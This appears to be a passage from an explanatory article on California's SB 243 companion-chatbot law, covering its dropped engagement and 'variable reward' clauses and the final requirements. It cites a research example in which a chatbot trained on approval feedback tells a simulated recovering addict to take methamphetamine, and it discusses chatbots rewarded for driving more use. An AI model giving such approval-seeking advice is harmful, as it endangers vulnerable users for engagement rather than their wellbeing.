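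Companion chatbots, such as those from Replika and Character.AI, have no such result to check, because the conversation is the product. According to the California committee's July 2025 analysis, Character.AI had more than 20 million users, who spent an average of around two hours a day on it.

### Unpredictable rewards in a California bill

That analysis was for Senate Bill 243, California's law on companion chatbots. The draft of 3 July 2025 told companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, or from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". A later analysis by the California Legislature called such rewards a "variable reinforcement schedule", the behaviourist term for the pattern that critics see in slot machines and social media.

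The committee supported its case with an example from Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot tells Pedro, a taxi driver recovering from addiction, to take methamphetamine to get through the week. The committee did not mention that Pedro was a simulated user or that the researchers had trained the chatbot on feedback that rewarded such answers. The example shows what training on approval can produce, but it isn't evidence about any product on sale at the time.

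Legislators removed the clause on rewards and engagement before the final votes, along with a requirement for independent audits. Tech Oversight, a campaign group that had backed the bill, withdrew its support over the amendments of 4 September. It wrote in *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025) that the amendments would give parents a false sense of protection. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 13 October.

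As signed, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, and from July 2027 they must report on it each year. If companies know a user is a minor, they must remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

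The deleted clause would have been hard to apply. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a chatbot will praise people at unpredictable intervals even if nobody designed it to. The ban on encouraging more use would have applied more clearly to reward models like Chai's, though a company could have argued that people use its chatbot more because the answers are better. Under the law as passed, a company can still reward its chatbot for every extra message a teenager sends, as long as the chatbot reminds the teenager to take a break every three hours and the company meets the other requirements.
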